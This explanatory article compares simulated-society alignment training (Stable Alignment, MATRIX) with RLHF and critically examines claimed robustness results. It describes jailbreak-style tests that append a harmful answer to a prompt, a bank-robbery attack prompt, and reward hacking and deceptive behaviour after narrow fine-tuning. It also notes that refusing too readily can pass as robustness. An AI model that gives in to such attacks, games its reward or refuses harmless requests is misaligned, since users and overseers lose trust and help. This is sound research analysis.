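# Whether training in simulated societies makes language models more robust than RLHF

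## What do simulated-society training, RLHF and robustness mean?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Simulated-society training and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways of adjusting how it behaves. In simulated-society training, researchers have a group of language-model agents answer questions, criticise one another and revise their answers, then train another model on the record. In RLHF, the better-known method, people compare answers and the model learns to produce the sort they prefer. Some advocates of simulated societies say that models trained in them withstand hostile prompts better than RLHF models do.

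The claim comes mainly from Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, who call their method Stable Alignment. They argue that current models learn "in isolation" from their training text, which leaves them weak in unfamiliar situations and open to attack. They propose learning from simulated social interaction to help with both problems. The work is old for this field. It first appeared in May 2023, as *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions* (2023), and the model it trained had 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. But a more general claim, about social alignment rather than resistance to attack, is still repeated. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) treats it as established that simulating such a society aligns models better than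 reward-based methods do.

Liu and colleagues attacked models by adding a harmful answer to the end of the prompt. For example, the ordinary prompt might ask a chatbot what to do about a neighbour who plays loud music at night, and the adversarial version would add advice to threaten the neighbour. A model that just continues the text will tend to give similar advice, while a robust model gives the same decent answer it would have given to the ordinary prompt. This is a mild example of a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model give a response it was trained not to give.

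### How RLHF works

The standard RLHF recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned the text predictor GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example responses. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with these answers.

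The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs of a better and a worse answer, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, its prediction of how highly people would rate the answer.

The usual way to connect such numbers to human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out compactly. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

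P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. That chance rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

RLHF captures human preferences roughly. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and a reward model trained on some contractors' choices predicted the others' choices about 70% of the time. The preferences also came from a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

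In the last step the language model writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy, and the step policy optimization. Its objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is the policy π's answer, r is the reward model's score and E is the average over prompts and answers. The second term is a penalty, and β sets its strength. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π_ref, normally the model produced by SFT. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.

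The objective penalizes moving away from the starting model because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it trained on. If the policy moves far enough, it will find bad answers that score well, a failure known as reward hacking. Rafailov and colleagues give the best policy under this objective in closed form: multiply each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores two points higher, then with β = 1 the higher-scoring one ends up about seven times as likely. With β = 0.5 it ends up about 55 times as likely, so a smaller β means trusting the reward model more.

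The RLHF objective is an average over x, the prompts in the training set. This matters for robustness because the objective doesn't directly reward good behaviour on kinds of prompt that the set lacks, such as a question with a harmful answer attached. Whether good behaviour carries over to such prompts has to be tested, and RLHF has a better record here than the word "isolation" suggests. InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, though both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which is still being updated, judges that RLHF generalises far better across domains than SFT does.

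Lambert also writes that RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside SFT and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. So a 2023 experiment in which a model beats RLHF compares it with only one part of what developers now use.

### SFT, DPO, RLAIF and distillation

SFT alone gives a model examples of what to write but none of what to avoid. The preference methods add comparisons between better and worse responses, each taken as a whole.

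Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the preference pairs but drops the separate reward model. It can do this because rearranging the closed-form solution above gives each answer an implied reward, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability at the start of training. DPO raises the implied reward of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, without reinforcement learning. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as effective as ordinary RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue.

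In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model supplies the preferences. The method comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which trained a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. A model first criticised and revised its own answers using written principles, and trained on the revisions. An AI model then chose the better of two answers, and those choices replaced human ones. AI-written criticism and revision were therefore already used as training material before anyone built simulated societies to produce them.

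Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but not very biased, while AI preferences are consistent but biased, so training on AI preferences systematically passes any bias in them to the model. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports the criticism that many of RLAIF's gains may come simply from using a much stronger model as the critic.

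That would make RLAIF partly a case of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the common form, in which a weaker model learns from answers or preferences written by a powerful and well-behaved one. The same concern applies to simulated societies. If the agents are stronger than the model that later trains on their conversations, the procedure is at least partly distillation.

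### What a simulated society is, and why it might help

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agent as something that acts, observes the effects of its actions and adapts. A language-model agent is a model plus a layer of ordinary code that prompts it, keeps track of its state and passes its output on. A simulated society is a set of such agents that interact under fixed rules, while researchers record or reward the exchanges. Designers first used these societies for rehearsal, for instance to see how an online community might go wrong before launching it. Using one as a source of training data is a further step. The "society" need not even contain several models: in MATRIX, the method of *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (2024), one model plays everyone whom its answer would affect.

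The argument for training in simulated societies starts from how people learn norms. Liu and colleagues point out that humans learn them by interacting, as we do something, see how others react, and adjust. A child who grabs a toy hears a protest, perhaps with a reason, and tries asking next time. Language models get little of this interaction. Pretraining gives them mostly finished text, SFT gives them good answers, and RLHF reduces people's reactions to a single number. The record of a simulated exchange keeps the bad attempt, the complaint, the reason for it, and the corrected attempt. A model that learns from all of these might learn what makes an answer bad, and so recognise a bad answer in an unfamiliar form.

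This argument has some merit, but the comparison with children supports it less than it seems to. "Isolation" is a fair description of pretraining but an odd one of RLHF, where real people give the feedback. The peers in a simulated society are programs that learned from much the same text as the model they are supposed to socialise. Cao and colleagues class social interaction as feedback from an environment, separate from feedback by other models, but this distinction is less clear when the environment consists of other models.

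For another, the child takes part. In Stable Alignment the model under training did not: the researchers kept it out of the simulation, and it studied other agents' conversations afterwards. That is closer to learning manners from novels. (One can learn a fair amount about manners from novels.)

Any simulation also differs from the real world. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated society uses only text, treats norms as fixed, works in English and probably reflects mainstream values. *Towards Objectively Benchmarking Social Intelligence for Language Agents at Action Level* (2024), which tests agents on social tasks in a sandbox, also acknowledges a gap between the sandbox and reality.

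The remaining argument is that a model may learn more from records of mistakes and repairs than from finished answers. This is plausible, but it would be just as plausible if a single model or a human editor, rather than a simulated society, had written the records.

### Three kinds of robustness

Calling a model robust doesn't specify what it is robust to. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu et al., 2023) lists robustness among the four main aims of alignment research. Much of the difficulty comes from distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model is trained in and those it is tested or used in. Three kinds of shift matter here, and they are easy to confuse.

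In a jailbreak, an opponent searches for prompts that make the model fail and keeps whatever works. Harmless changes arise without an opponent, as when a user words a question unusually or raises a topic missing from the training data, and the model should behave as well as before. Later changes in training or incentives may also undo good behaviour, as when a company fine-tunes the model for a new job or uses it where success depends on sales or votes. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) recounts experiments by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning on narrow, unsafe datasets made models harmful or deceptive well outside the subject of the data.

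The usual measure for jailbreaks is the attack success rate, which is the number of attacks that obtain the forbidden kind of response divided by the number tried. If 12 attacks out of 200 work, the rate is 6%. The figure depends on which attacks the testers chose, who or what decides that a response counts as a failure, and how many tries the attacker gets. If each try had an independent 6% chance, an attacker with 20 tries would succeed at least once about 71% of the time.

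An average quality rating is a different measure and can hide failures. On a scale from 1 to 10, a model that scores 10 on four out of five prompts and 1 on the fifth still averages 8.2.

The invented figures below show how a model could improve on one kind of robustness and not on the others.

| Invented test | Before the new training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, bad answer appended to the question | 40% | 6% |
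| Attack success rate, other jailbreaks | 40% | 37% |
| Harmless questions answered properly when reworded | 92% | 81% |
| Attack success rate, bad answer appended, after later fine-tuning on an unrelated task | 45% | 43% |

Suppose the new training contained thousands of prompts with a bad answer in them. The model gets very good at handling those prompts but hardly improves at anything else. It also starts to overreact to harmless requests. When a teacher pastes in a rude letter and asks for help with the grammar, the model now gives a lecture. Then someone fine-tunes the model to write product descriptions, and most of the gain disappears. A paper that reported only the first row would be accurate but would mislead its readers.

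### Disposition and learned response

People who call a model robust often mean that training has changed its dispositions, which is a stronger claim. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones unlike the training data. The term describes patterns of behaviour and implies nothing about an inner life. Dispositions come in degrees, since a tendency may hold across a wide or narrow range of situations.

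Robust behavior differs from a learned response to a familiar kind of prompt. Similarly, an employee who never lies to the boss may be honest, or may have learned that the boss checks. We can't tell which if we only watch the employee's meetings with the boss.

Machine learning has a well-known example of the same ambiguity, which Ji and colleagues discuss under the name goal misgeneralization. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to run through levels and collect a coin at the end, so it seemed to have learned to go for the coin. When experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It could still play the game skilfully, but it had not learned the goal that people had inferred from its behaviour.

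Training on many prompts that contain a bad answer, each followed by criticism and a better one, may teach a model to avoid harmful advice in general. It may instead teach the model to contradict any answer at the end of a prompt. In either case, the model would reject the threat attached to the question about the noisy neighbour and suggest something civil, so a high score on such prompts doesn't show which of the two it learned.

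## How does Stable Alignment work, and how did it score against RLHF?

Stable Alignment consists of a simulation called Sandbox and a procedure for training a small model on the simulation's records. Liu and colleagues ran Sandbox with large commercial models from OpenAI and used the records to train LLaMA 7B, an openly available model from Meta. They then compared the trained model with copies of LLaMA 7B trained in other ways, including with a version of RLHF.

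### Sandbox

Sandbox is a ten-by-ten grid with one agent in each cell. Liu and colleagues built three such societies, each made up of 100 copies of a single OpenAI model (text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 or GPT-4). The prompt for a new answer includes the agent's number, from 1 to 100, and one of its earlier answers, but doesn't assign it a name, job or set of opinions. Any variety among the agents must therefore come from chance in the model's output and from differences in what they have stored.

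Each agent has a memory of the questions it has answered, its answers, and the ratings and comments they received. When a new question arrives, the software looks for the most similar question in that memory. If the two are similar enough, it adds the agent's old answer to the prompt so that the new answer will be consistent with it. Liu and colleagues consider the memory essential, since without it an agent could not build on earlier rounds.

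A second kind of agent, the observer, has no memory and only gives ratings. ChatGPT played all the observers, rating each answer from 1 to 7 on alignment, meaning how well it fits shared social values, and on engagement, meaning how much one would want to keep talking to whoever gave it. The simulation ends when the product of the two average ratings stops rising. Using the product discourages agents from refusing everything. An answer that scores 7 for alignment and 2 for engagement has a product of 14, compared with 25 for one that scores 5 on both.

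The agents discussed 9,662 questions from Anthropic's preference dataset, chosen because they were controversial or risky. Agents played by larger models generally did better, but moving from the 6.8-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to the 175-billion one did not significantly improve results. Societies of models that had already had alignment training reached higher ratings in fewer rounds. This complicates presenting the method as an alternative to RLHF, because OpenAI had used reward models to train two of the three models that played the agents, so the society starts with some of what RLHF teaches.

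### One question through Back-Scatter

The agents interact under a protocol that Liu and colleagues call Back-Scatter. One of their example questions is how to steal money from a cash register without getting caught. The exchange below follows the protocol's steps, but its details are invented.

The question goes to the central agent for this round, which writes a draft. The draft might suggest waiting until the manager goes on a break. The software then selects other agents, nearby or further away on the grid, and leaves out a random share of them, since people also consult only a few of those around them.

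Each selected agent receives the question and the draft, rates the draft from 1 to 7 for both alignment and engagement, and gives a reason for each rating. One agent might give the draft a 1 for alignment because theft harms the shop's owner. Another might give it a 2 and add that the person asking may be short of money.

The central agent then revises its draft using these comments and its memory. The new answer might decline to help with the theft and suggest asking the employer for an advance on wages. Observers rate both answers, perhaps giving the draft a 1 and the revision a 6 for alignment. The central agent stores the revision in its memory, where it will constrain answers to similar questions.

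The agents' prompt already contains the norms. It describes a good answer as harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful, with a line of explanation for each quality. Liu and colleagues nevertheless present Sandbox as a way to let social norms emerge, in contrast to methods that start from predefined rules. The agents apply this short constitution much as the model in Constitutional AI applies its written principles. Sandbox adds several commentators, numerical ratings and a memory.

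The Stable Alignment paper also describes each stored answer as a group consensus. That seems too strong, because the central agent writes the revision alone and the protocol has no step in which the commentators accept or reject it.

### The three training stages

The Sandbox records contain a question, several answers of different quality, a rating for each answer, and comments explaining the ratings. Liu and colleagues turn these into three kinds of training example. The counts in the table come from the Stable Alignment project's code page and describe the project's second, larger dataset.

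| Stage | What the prompt contains | What the model must write | Training method | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A question | A highly rated answer | Contrastive loss | 48,800 |
| Self-critic | A question and an answer, good or bad | Feedback on the answer | SFT | 94,600 |
| Realignment | A question and a bad answer | Feedback and a better answer | Contrastive loss | 25,600 |

In the imitation stage, the model trains on the question about the cash register and several answers. Training makes the best answer more probable and the others less probable. This is close to ordinary preference training, except that each answer has a rating and the model can learn from more than two answers at a time.

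In the self-critic stage, the prompt contains the question and one of the answers, and the model learns to write the sort of comment a neighbouring agent wrote. The answer may be good, so the model can't succeed by objecting to everything. More than half of the examples are of this kind.

In the realignment stage, the prompt contains the question and the advice to wait for the manager's break. The model must explain what is wrong with that advice and then give the better answer. Liu and colleagues designed this stage to defend against jailbreaks, reasoning that many of them put bad behaviour into the prompt. The stage also closely resembles HH-A, their adversarial test, and without it the model's score on HH-A falls from 8.23 to 6.59.

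The realignment stage changed between versions of the work. In their July 2023 preprint, Liu and colleagues put the other agents' feedback in the prompt, and the model had to write only the revision. In the conference version, the model must also write the feedback. This is harder but closer to real use, where nobody gives the model a criticism of a bad suggestion before it answers.

### The contrastive loss

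Imitation and realignment use a loss that Liu and colleagues call contrastive preference optimization. A loss is a number that a model is trained to minimize. The ordinary SFT loss of an answer is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each of its tokens (words or pieces of words). More probable answers have a lower loss. A loss of 1.2 corresponds to a typical token probability of e^−1.2, or about 30%, and a loss of 1.5 corresponds to about 22%.

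Each training batch holds four answers to the same question. Write J_best for the SFT loss of the highest-rated answer, J_i for the loss of another answer, and r_best and r_i for their ratings. The total loss is

J = J_best + λ · Σ max( J_best − J_i + (r_best − r_i) · M, 0 )

The sum runs over all answers except the best. The first term makes the best answer more probable, as SFT would. The second term penalizes the model when a worse answer is not sufficiently less probable than the best one. The required difference in probability depends on the gap in ratings, multiplied by a constant M. The weight λ sets how much the penalties count.

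In a batch of two answers, the best might have a loss of 1.2 and the other a loss of 1.5, with ratings that differ by 4. If M is 0.1, the other answer's loss should be at least 0.4 higher than the best answer's. It is only 0.3 higher, so it falls short by 0.1. If λ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.02 and the total loss is 1.22.

Training can remove the penalty by making the other answer less probable until that answer's loss reaches 1.6, after which it no longer affects training. If the ratings had differed by 6, the required difference would have been 0.6, the shortfall 0.3 and the total loss 1.26. Training therefore lowers the probability of a terrible answer further than that of a mediocre one, whereas basic DPO uses only which of two answers is better.

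This loss needs no reward model. RLHF has to keep at least two models in memory during training, one that writes and one that scores, while Stable Alignment keeps only one because the agents rated the answers beforehand. It is therefore simpler and needs fewer computing resources, which is a large part of its appeal to Liu and colleagues. However, Stable Alignment has ratings only for answers that agents wrote earlier, so nothing in the training penalises new faults the model develops. In RLHF, the reward model scores whatever the model currently writes, including new kinds of bad answer that appear during training.

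### Where the paper and the code differ

The formula above comes from the main text of the conference paper, and the pseudocode in the appendix differs slightly. The formula sets each negative shortfall to zero before adding all the shortfalls up, while the pseudocode averages them first and sets the average to zero if it is negative.

The formula and the pseudocode can give different results when a batch has several worse answers. Suppose three of them have shortfalls of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.6, the last because the model already assigns that answer a very low probability. By the formula, the penalties sum to 0.2 and the total loss is 1.24. By the pseudocode, the average is about −0.13, so the penalty is zero and the total loss is 1.2. The very improbable answer would then cancel the penalties for the other two. The formula in the preprint differs from both, as it sums the penalties and divides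 by the batch size.

The Stable Alignment project's example training command sets the margin constant, M, to 10. If two answers' ratings differ by 4, the worse answer's loss would have to be 40 higher than the best one's to meet the margin, far more than readable text would reach. Even if the code first divides the ratings by 7, the length of the scale, the required difference is 5.7, and the model would have to give the worse answer's tokens a typical probability of about 0.1%.

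The penalty would then almost never reach zero. While it stays above zero, the rating gap only adds a constant to the loss, which doesn't change how training updates the model. So if the published model used this setting, training depended on which answer had the highest rating, but the size of the gap hardly mattered, and much of the purpose of graded ratings would be lost.

The number of examples is also unclear. The paper's main text gives 169,000, but its appendix gives about 42,000 for a first version of the data and 93,800 for a second. The project's page lists 93,800 for the first version and 169,000 for the second, so the appendix is probably out of date. Anyone repeating the experiment would still need to know which dataset the tested model was trained on, because the larger one has 25,600 realignment examples and the smaller one only 7,000.

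In the paper, Stable Alignment starts from Stanford's Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B trained on 52,000 instruction examples written by GPT-3. The model the project released had first gone through supervised fine-tuning on the human-preferred answers in Anthropic's dataset, so it had learned from human preferences before it trained on any data from the simulated society.

None of this shows that the reported scores are wrong. It does mean that the paper's description isn't enough to reproduce them exactly.

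### What the comparison compared

Training took about ten hours on eight A100 graphics processors, which is cheap. Liu and colleagues compared the result with LLaMA and Alpaca as they stood, and with Alpaca after SFT on the society's good answers. They also compared it with four methods that learn from better and worse answers:

- TRLX, an open-source implementation of RLHF
- DPO
- RRHF, which trains a model to rank answers in the right order
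- Chain-of-Hindsight, which puts the feedback into words and trains on the resulting text

They included ChatGPT for reference only, since OpenAI had not disclosed its data or training.

Liu and colleagues used data from Sandbox for every method they trained themselves, so no method had better material than the others. Their "RLHF" model therefore learned from records of simulated agents instead of people's judgments, which makes it closer to RLAIF. The experiment compares ways of using a simulated society's data, but it doesn't show whether such data is better than human feedback.

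The main test, HH, has 200 questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They come from the same Anthropic dataset as the questions in the simulation, though Liu and colleagues made sure the two sets didn't overlap. To make the adversarial version, HH-A, they added a misaligned response to the end of each question. People rated the models' answers from 1 (extremely misaligned) to 10 (extremely aligned).

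| Model | HH | HH-A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 4.34 ± 1.4 | 3.28 ± 1.3 | −1.06 |
| Alpaca | 5.49 ± 1.3 | 2.52 ± 1.5 | −2.97 |
| Alpaca with SFT | 6.31 ± 1.2 | 3.49 ± 1.7 | −2.82 |
| RLHF (TRLX) | 5.69 ± 1.7 | 5.22 ± 1.6 | −0.47 |
| Chain-of-Hindsight | 6.13 ± 1.5 | 5.72 ± 1.5 | −0.41 |
| DPO | 6.54 ± 1.6 | 5.83 ± 1.7 | −0.71 |
| RRHF | 6.40 ± 1.5 | 6.24 ± 1.6 | −0.16 |
| Stable Alignment | 7.35 ± 1.6 | 8.23 ± 1.4 | +0.88 |
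| ChatGPT | 7.72 ± 1.3 | 8.43 ± 1.6 | +0.71 |

Stable Alignment scored higher than every model except ChatGPT on both tests. It beat the RLHF baseline by 1.66 points on ordinary questions and by 3.01 on HH-A. These margins look large, and they are the main evidence for the claim that training in simulated societies makes models more robust than RLHF does.

But more than half of Stable Alignment's lead over RLHF on HH-A was already there without any attack. The appended answers lowered the RLHF model's score by only 0.47 points. It did badly on HH-A mostly because it did badly in general, and a weak RLHF baseline would produce the same pattern.

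Alpaca and Alpaca with SFT, which had trained only on examples to imitate, each lost almost three points. Liu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca had learned to complete any instruction blindly, which would explain why it did worse on HH-A than LLaMA, the model it started from. The four methods that also learn from bad answers each lost less than a point. The table's clearest lesson may be that a model needs to see bad answers during training, as it does in both RLHF and Stable Alignment.

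The table doesn't define its ± figures. If they are standard deviations over the 200 questions, the difference between Stable Alignment and the RLHF baseline on HH-A has a standard error of about 0.15. Chance could not then plausibly explain the gap of 3.01, but it could explain the gap of 0.20 between Stable Alignment and ChatGPT. However, the same table gives accuracies such as 0.78 ± 1.4, and a quantity between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. The ± figures for accuracy may be in percentage points, or they may measure something else.

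The preprint and the conference version give nearly the same HH-A scores but attribute them to different judges. In the preprint, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the answers, and the RLHF baseline scored 5.34, Stable Alignment 8.23 and ChatGPT 8.39. In the conference version, they report 5.22, 8.23 and 8.43 as human ratings. GPT-4 may simply have judged much as people do, but the agreement is remarkably close for a ten-point scale, and I'd hesitate to count the human scores as a second, independent result.

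*SOTOPIA-π* (2024) reports that model judges overrate agents trained specifically for social interaction. It studied role-played conversations, so the bias may not carry over to answers about cash registers, but the finding is still a reason to prefer the human ratings if they are indeed separate.

### Is HH-A much of an attack?

The appended bad answer lowered LLaMA's score but raised the scores of Stable Alignment and ChatGPT, which is odd because an attack is supposed to make a model behave worse.

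The most likely explanation is that the bad answer works as a hint. Without it, a good reply to the question about the noisy neighbour needs some judgment about what might help. When the prompt includes advice to threaten the neighbour, a model that recognises the advice as bad can get a high alignment rating by rejecting it and explaining why. HH-A separates such a model well from one that just continues the text, but it may be easier than the ordinary test for a model that recognises the bad advice.

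Two models that hadn't trained on Sandbox data also scored higher on HH-A than on HH. One was ChatGPT. The other was Unicorn, a large version of Google's PaLM 2, which scored 7.33 on HH and 8.31 on HH-A before Liu and colleagues gave it any Stable Alignment training. So a higher score on HH-A doesn't by itself show that a model has memorised the test's format. It does suggest that HH-A is not hard for reasonably well-trained models.

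Results on other base models support the same conclusion. Stable Alignment raised Bison, a smaller PaLM 2 model, from 4.34 to 8.39 on HH-A, but raised Unicorn only from 8.31 to 8.44. With LLaMA 2 7B as the base, the score was 8.34. Models of very different ability all ended up between 8.2 and 8.5, close to ChatGPT's score. Stable Alignment may make them all equally robust, but it seems more likely that HH-A isn't sensitive enough to measure the differences between them at that level.

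ChatGPT's score is also a problem for the paper's argument. Liu and colleagues motivate their method partly by citing reports that jailbreaks work on models trained with reward models. But ChatGPT, the best-known model of that kind, scored slightly higher on HH-A than the LLaMA 7B model they trained with Stable Alignment. If the reports are right, HH-A misses the jailbreaks they describe. If HH-A is a good measure of resistance to jailbreaks, then OpenAI's version of RLHF had already produced a model as robust as theirs. ChatGPT had a different base model and undisclosed training, so its score can't settle which method is better, but it does show that RLHF doesn't inevitably leave a model weak on this test.

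Liu and colleagues also print the models' answers to some hand-written attacks. In one, the user asks how to rob a bank like in the movies, says they plan to destroy the alarm system first, and asks for the next step. Alpaca suggested researching how bank alarms work, while ChatGPT and Stable Alignment refused. These attacks are closer to what people usually mean by a jailbreak, but there are only a handful, and an attacker who saw the refusals would try something else.

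### Scores on other subjects

Four other benchmarks cover topics that the simulation did not. Moral Stories describes a situation and offers a moral and an immoral action. MIC contains chatbot replies that follow or violate rules of thumb about morality. The part of ETHICS that Liu and colleagues used concerns duties, and TruthfulQA contrasts true answers with popular misinformation.

The researchers used each model's probabilities to measure how strongly the question was connected with each candidate answer, so the models didn't write anything for these tests. The figures are the share of questions where the better candidate scored highest.

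| Model | Moral Stories | MIC | ETHICS | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| RLHF (TRLX) | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| DPO | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| RRHF | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Stable Alignment | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| ChatGPT | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

These results are better evidence of generalisation than those on HH-A, because their topics and format are less similar to the realignment data. Stable Alignment beat the RLHF baseline by 0.12 to 0.26. But the baseline was weak. It scored 0.52 on Moral Stories, where guessing would score 0.50 if each item offers one good and one bad action.

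RRHF is a more informative comparison because it used the same data and, like Stable Alignment, learned from ratings without reinforcement learning. It scored within 0.06 of Stable Alignment on everything except TruthfulQA, where the gap was a substantial 0.15. The method's design doesn't obviously explain that gap. Writing feedback on false answers may teach a model something about falsehood, or the gap may come from knowledge passed on from GPT-4.

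The four benchmarks test whether a model's preferences extend to unfamiliar subjects. The model only has to recognise the better of two answers, and no opponent tries to mislead it, so the benchmarks don't measure how well it answers under pressure.

Liu and colleagues also tested robustness on RealToxicPrompts, a collection of prompts that tend to draw toxic text out of a model. Stable Alignment raised Alpaca's score from 10.6 to 13.7, where higher is better. They report no RLHF baseline for this test, so the results can't be used to compare Stable Alignment with RLHF. General knowledge did not suffer, as the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, moved from 33.7 to 34.2. *SOTOPIA-π* likewise reports that training for social interaction left its model's MMLU performance intact.

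### What people preferred

Liu and colleagues also had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compare two models' answers to the same question and choose the better-aligned one, or neither. They collected 1,000 judgments for each pair of models. Stable Alignment won more than half of its comparisons with every other model except ChatGPT, and its advantage was larger on HH-A than on HH.

The paper reports that people judged Stable Alignment at least as good as ChatGPT in 66% of comparisons on HH and 69% on HH-A, including ties. They preferred ChatGPT in the other 34% and 31%. That is a good result for a 7-billion-parameter model after ten hours of training.

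The instructions for these workers defined alignment as harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful, in almost the same words as the prompt that Sandbox agents had used to rate one another. Stable Alignment was therefore trained, in effect, on the criteria used to judge it. The other methods that learned from Sandbox ratings, including the RLHF baseline, had a similar advantage, so this doesn't weaken the comparison with RLHF much. ChatGPT didn't have this advantage, and judges using a different definition of alignment might have favoured it more.

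In a separate study, 206 adults in the United States rated answers from four models on a seven-point scale for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, impartiality and engagement. They were recruited through CloudResearch, a service that supplies survey participants. For harmlessness, Stable Alignment averaged 5.52 and ChatGPT 5.69, both well above the 4.25 of Alpaca with SFT. For engagement, Stable Alignment averaged 4.68 and ChatGPT 4.15. Stable Alignment's leads over Alpaca with SFT in harmlessness and over ChatGPT in engagement were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Participants rated Stable Alignment and ChatGPT about the same on the other qualities.

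The fourth model was RRHF, which improved on harmlessness but did worse elsewhere. The study included neither TRLX nor DPO, so ChatGPT was the only RLHF model in it. It also provides little evidence about robustness, since Liu and colleagues mention no adversarial prompts in their account of it. It does support their claim that their model is more pleasant to talk to than ChatGPT was in 2023. With standard deviations around 1.8, the difference of 0.53 is real but modest.

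### Known limits and an outside test

Liu and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the trained model, besides the simulation's reliance on text, English and fixed norms. The model sometimes gives generic answers, which they attribute partly to the small size of LLaMA 7B. They trained it only on single questions and answers, not longer conversations. They would like a later version to work out the intent behind a request instead of rejecting anything that looks dangerous.

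Liu and colleagues criticise other models for reciting canned refusals, but all three Stable Alignment answers they print to questions about taking money from a bank open by apologising and saying that the model cannot provide what the user wants. A model that refuses too readily can look robust on a test full of bad requests. They did not separately measure how often the Stable Alignment model refuses harmless requests.

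No one seems to have independently replicated the HH-A result. *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*, which introduced MATRIX, comes closest. It used Stable Alignment as one of its baselines on a 30-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 compared answers to 100 questions from each of four datasets, most of them harmful requests.

The model trained with MATRIX beat Stable Alignment in 73% to 80% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. It beat the same base model without alignment training in 80% to 84%. On one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, both figures were 80%. Stable Alignment was only slightly harder to beat than the base model, which suggests that it didn't make the base model much safer.

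This is indirect evidence, since GPT-4 never compared Stable Alignment directly with the untrained model. Win rates also don't measure margins, so a much-improved model can still lose most of its comparisons to a better one. The MATRIX researchers had an interest in their own method doing well, and a rival's version of a baseline often does worse than the original. None of their four datasets used the HH-A format, which attaches a bad answer to each question. But that also makes the result interesting, because without those bad answers, the large advantage that Liu and colleagues had reported was hard to find.

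## How does training on self-simulated scenes compare with RLHF-style training?

MATRIX, the method that beat Stable Alignment in those comparisons, needs neither human feedback nor a stronger model. *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* names the method after a monopolylogue, a show in which one performer plays every part, because a single language model plays everyone in the scene. The model simulates what would happen if somebody followed its advice, uses the result to criticise the advice, and writes a better answer. It is later trained on these better answers.

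If this works, simulated scenes can do more than pass on a stronger teacher's good behaviour. The results support this fairly well for plainly stated harmful requests, but they don't cover jailbreaks. The closest baseline to RLHF was a form of RLAIF.

### From first answer to training data

The MATRIX paper illustrates its procedure with a user who asks how to steal money from a bank. The first answer lists ways to do it. The paper's main base model is Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored, an open chatbot without alignment training.

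The software then prompts the model to list who would be involved if the user acted on this answer. The model lists a robber with money troubles, a bank employee and a police officer, and gives each a few character traits. The robber stands in for the user. The software splits the first answer into steps, and the robber carries them out one at a time while the others react. Scenes can also contain objects, whose condition the model tracks in words.

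The same model, given different instructions, also acts as the social modulator, which runs the scene. Whenever a character acts, the modulator checks whether the action is plausible given what has happened so far, and rejects it if not. It also decides which characters would notice the action, so that the police officer doesn't react to a plan he couldn't know about. Then it writes a short critique of whether the action could do harm or conflict with society's values, and stores the action and the critique in its memory.

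In the bank scene, the robber studies the building, the employee tries to talk him out of the robbery, the robber gets away with the money, and the officer investigates. A scene ends when nobody has anything left to do, when the modulator finds that the story no longer makes sense, or, in the experiments, after 12 interactions. The modulator then summarises its memory. Here, the summary is that the plan would endanger lives, traumatise people and weaken trust in banks. The model then uses the question, its first answer and the summary to write a new answer.

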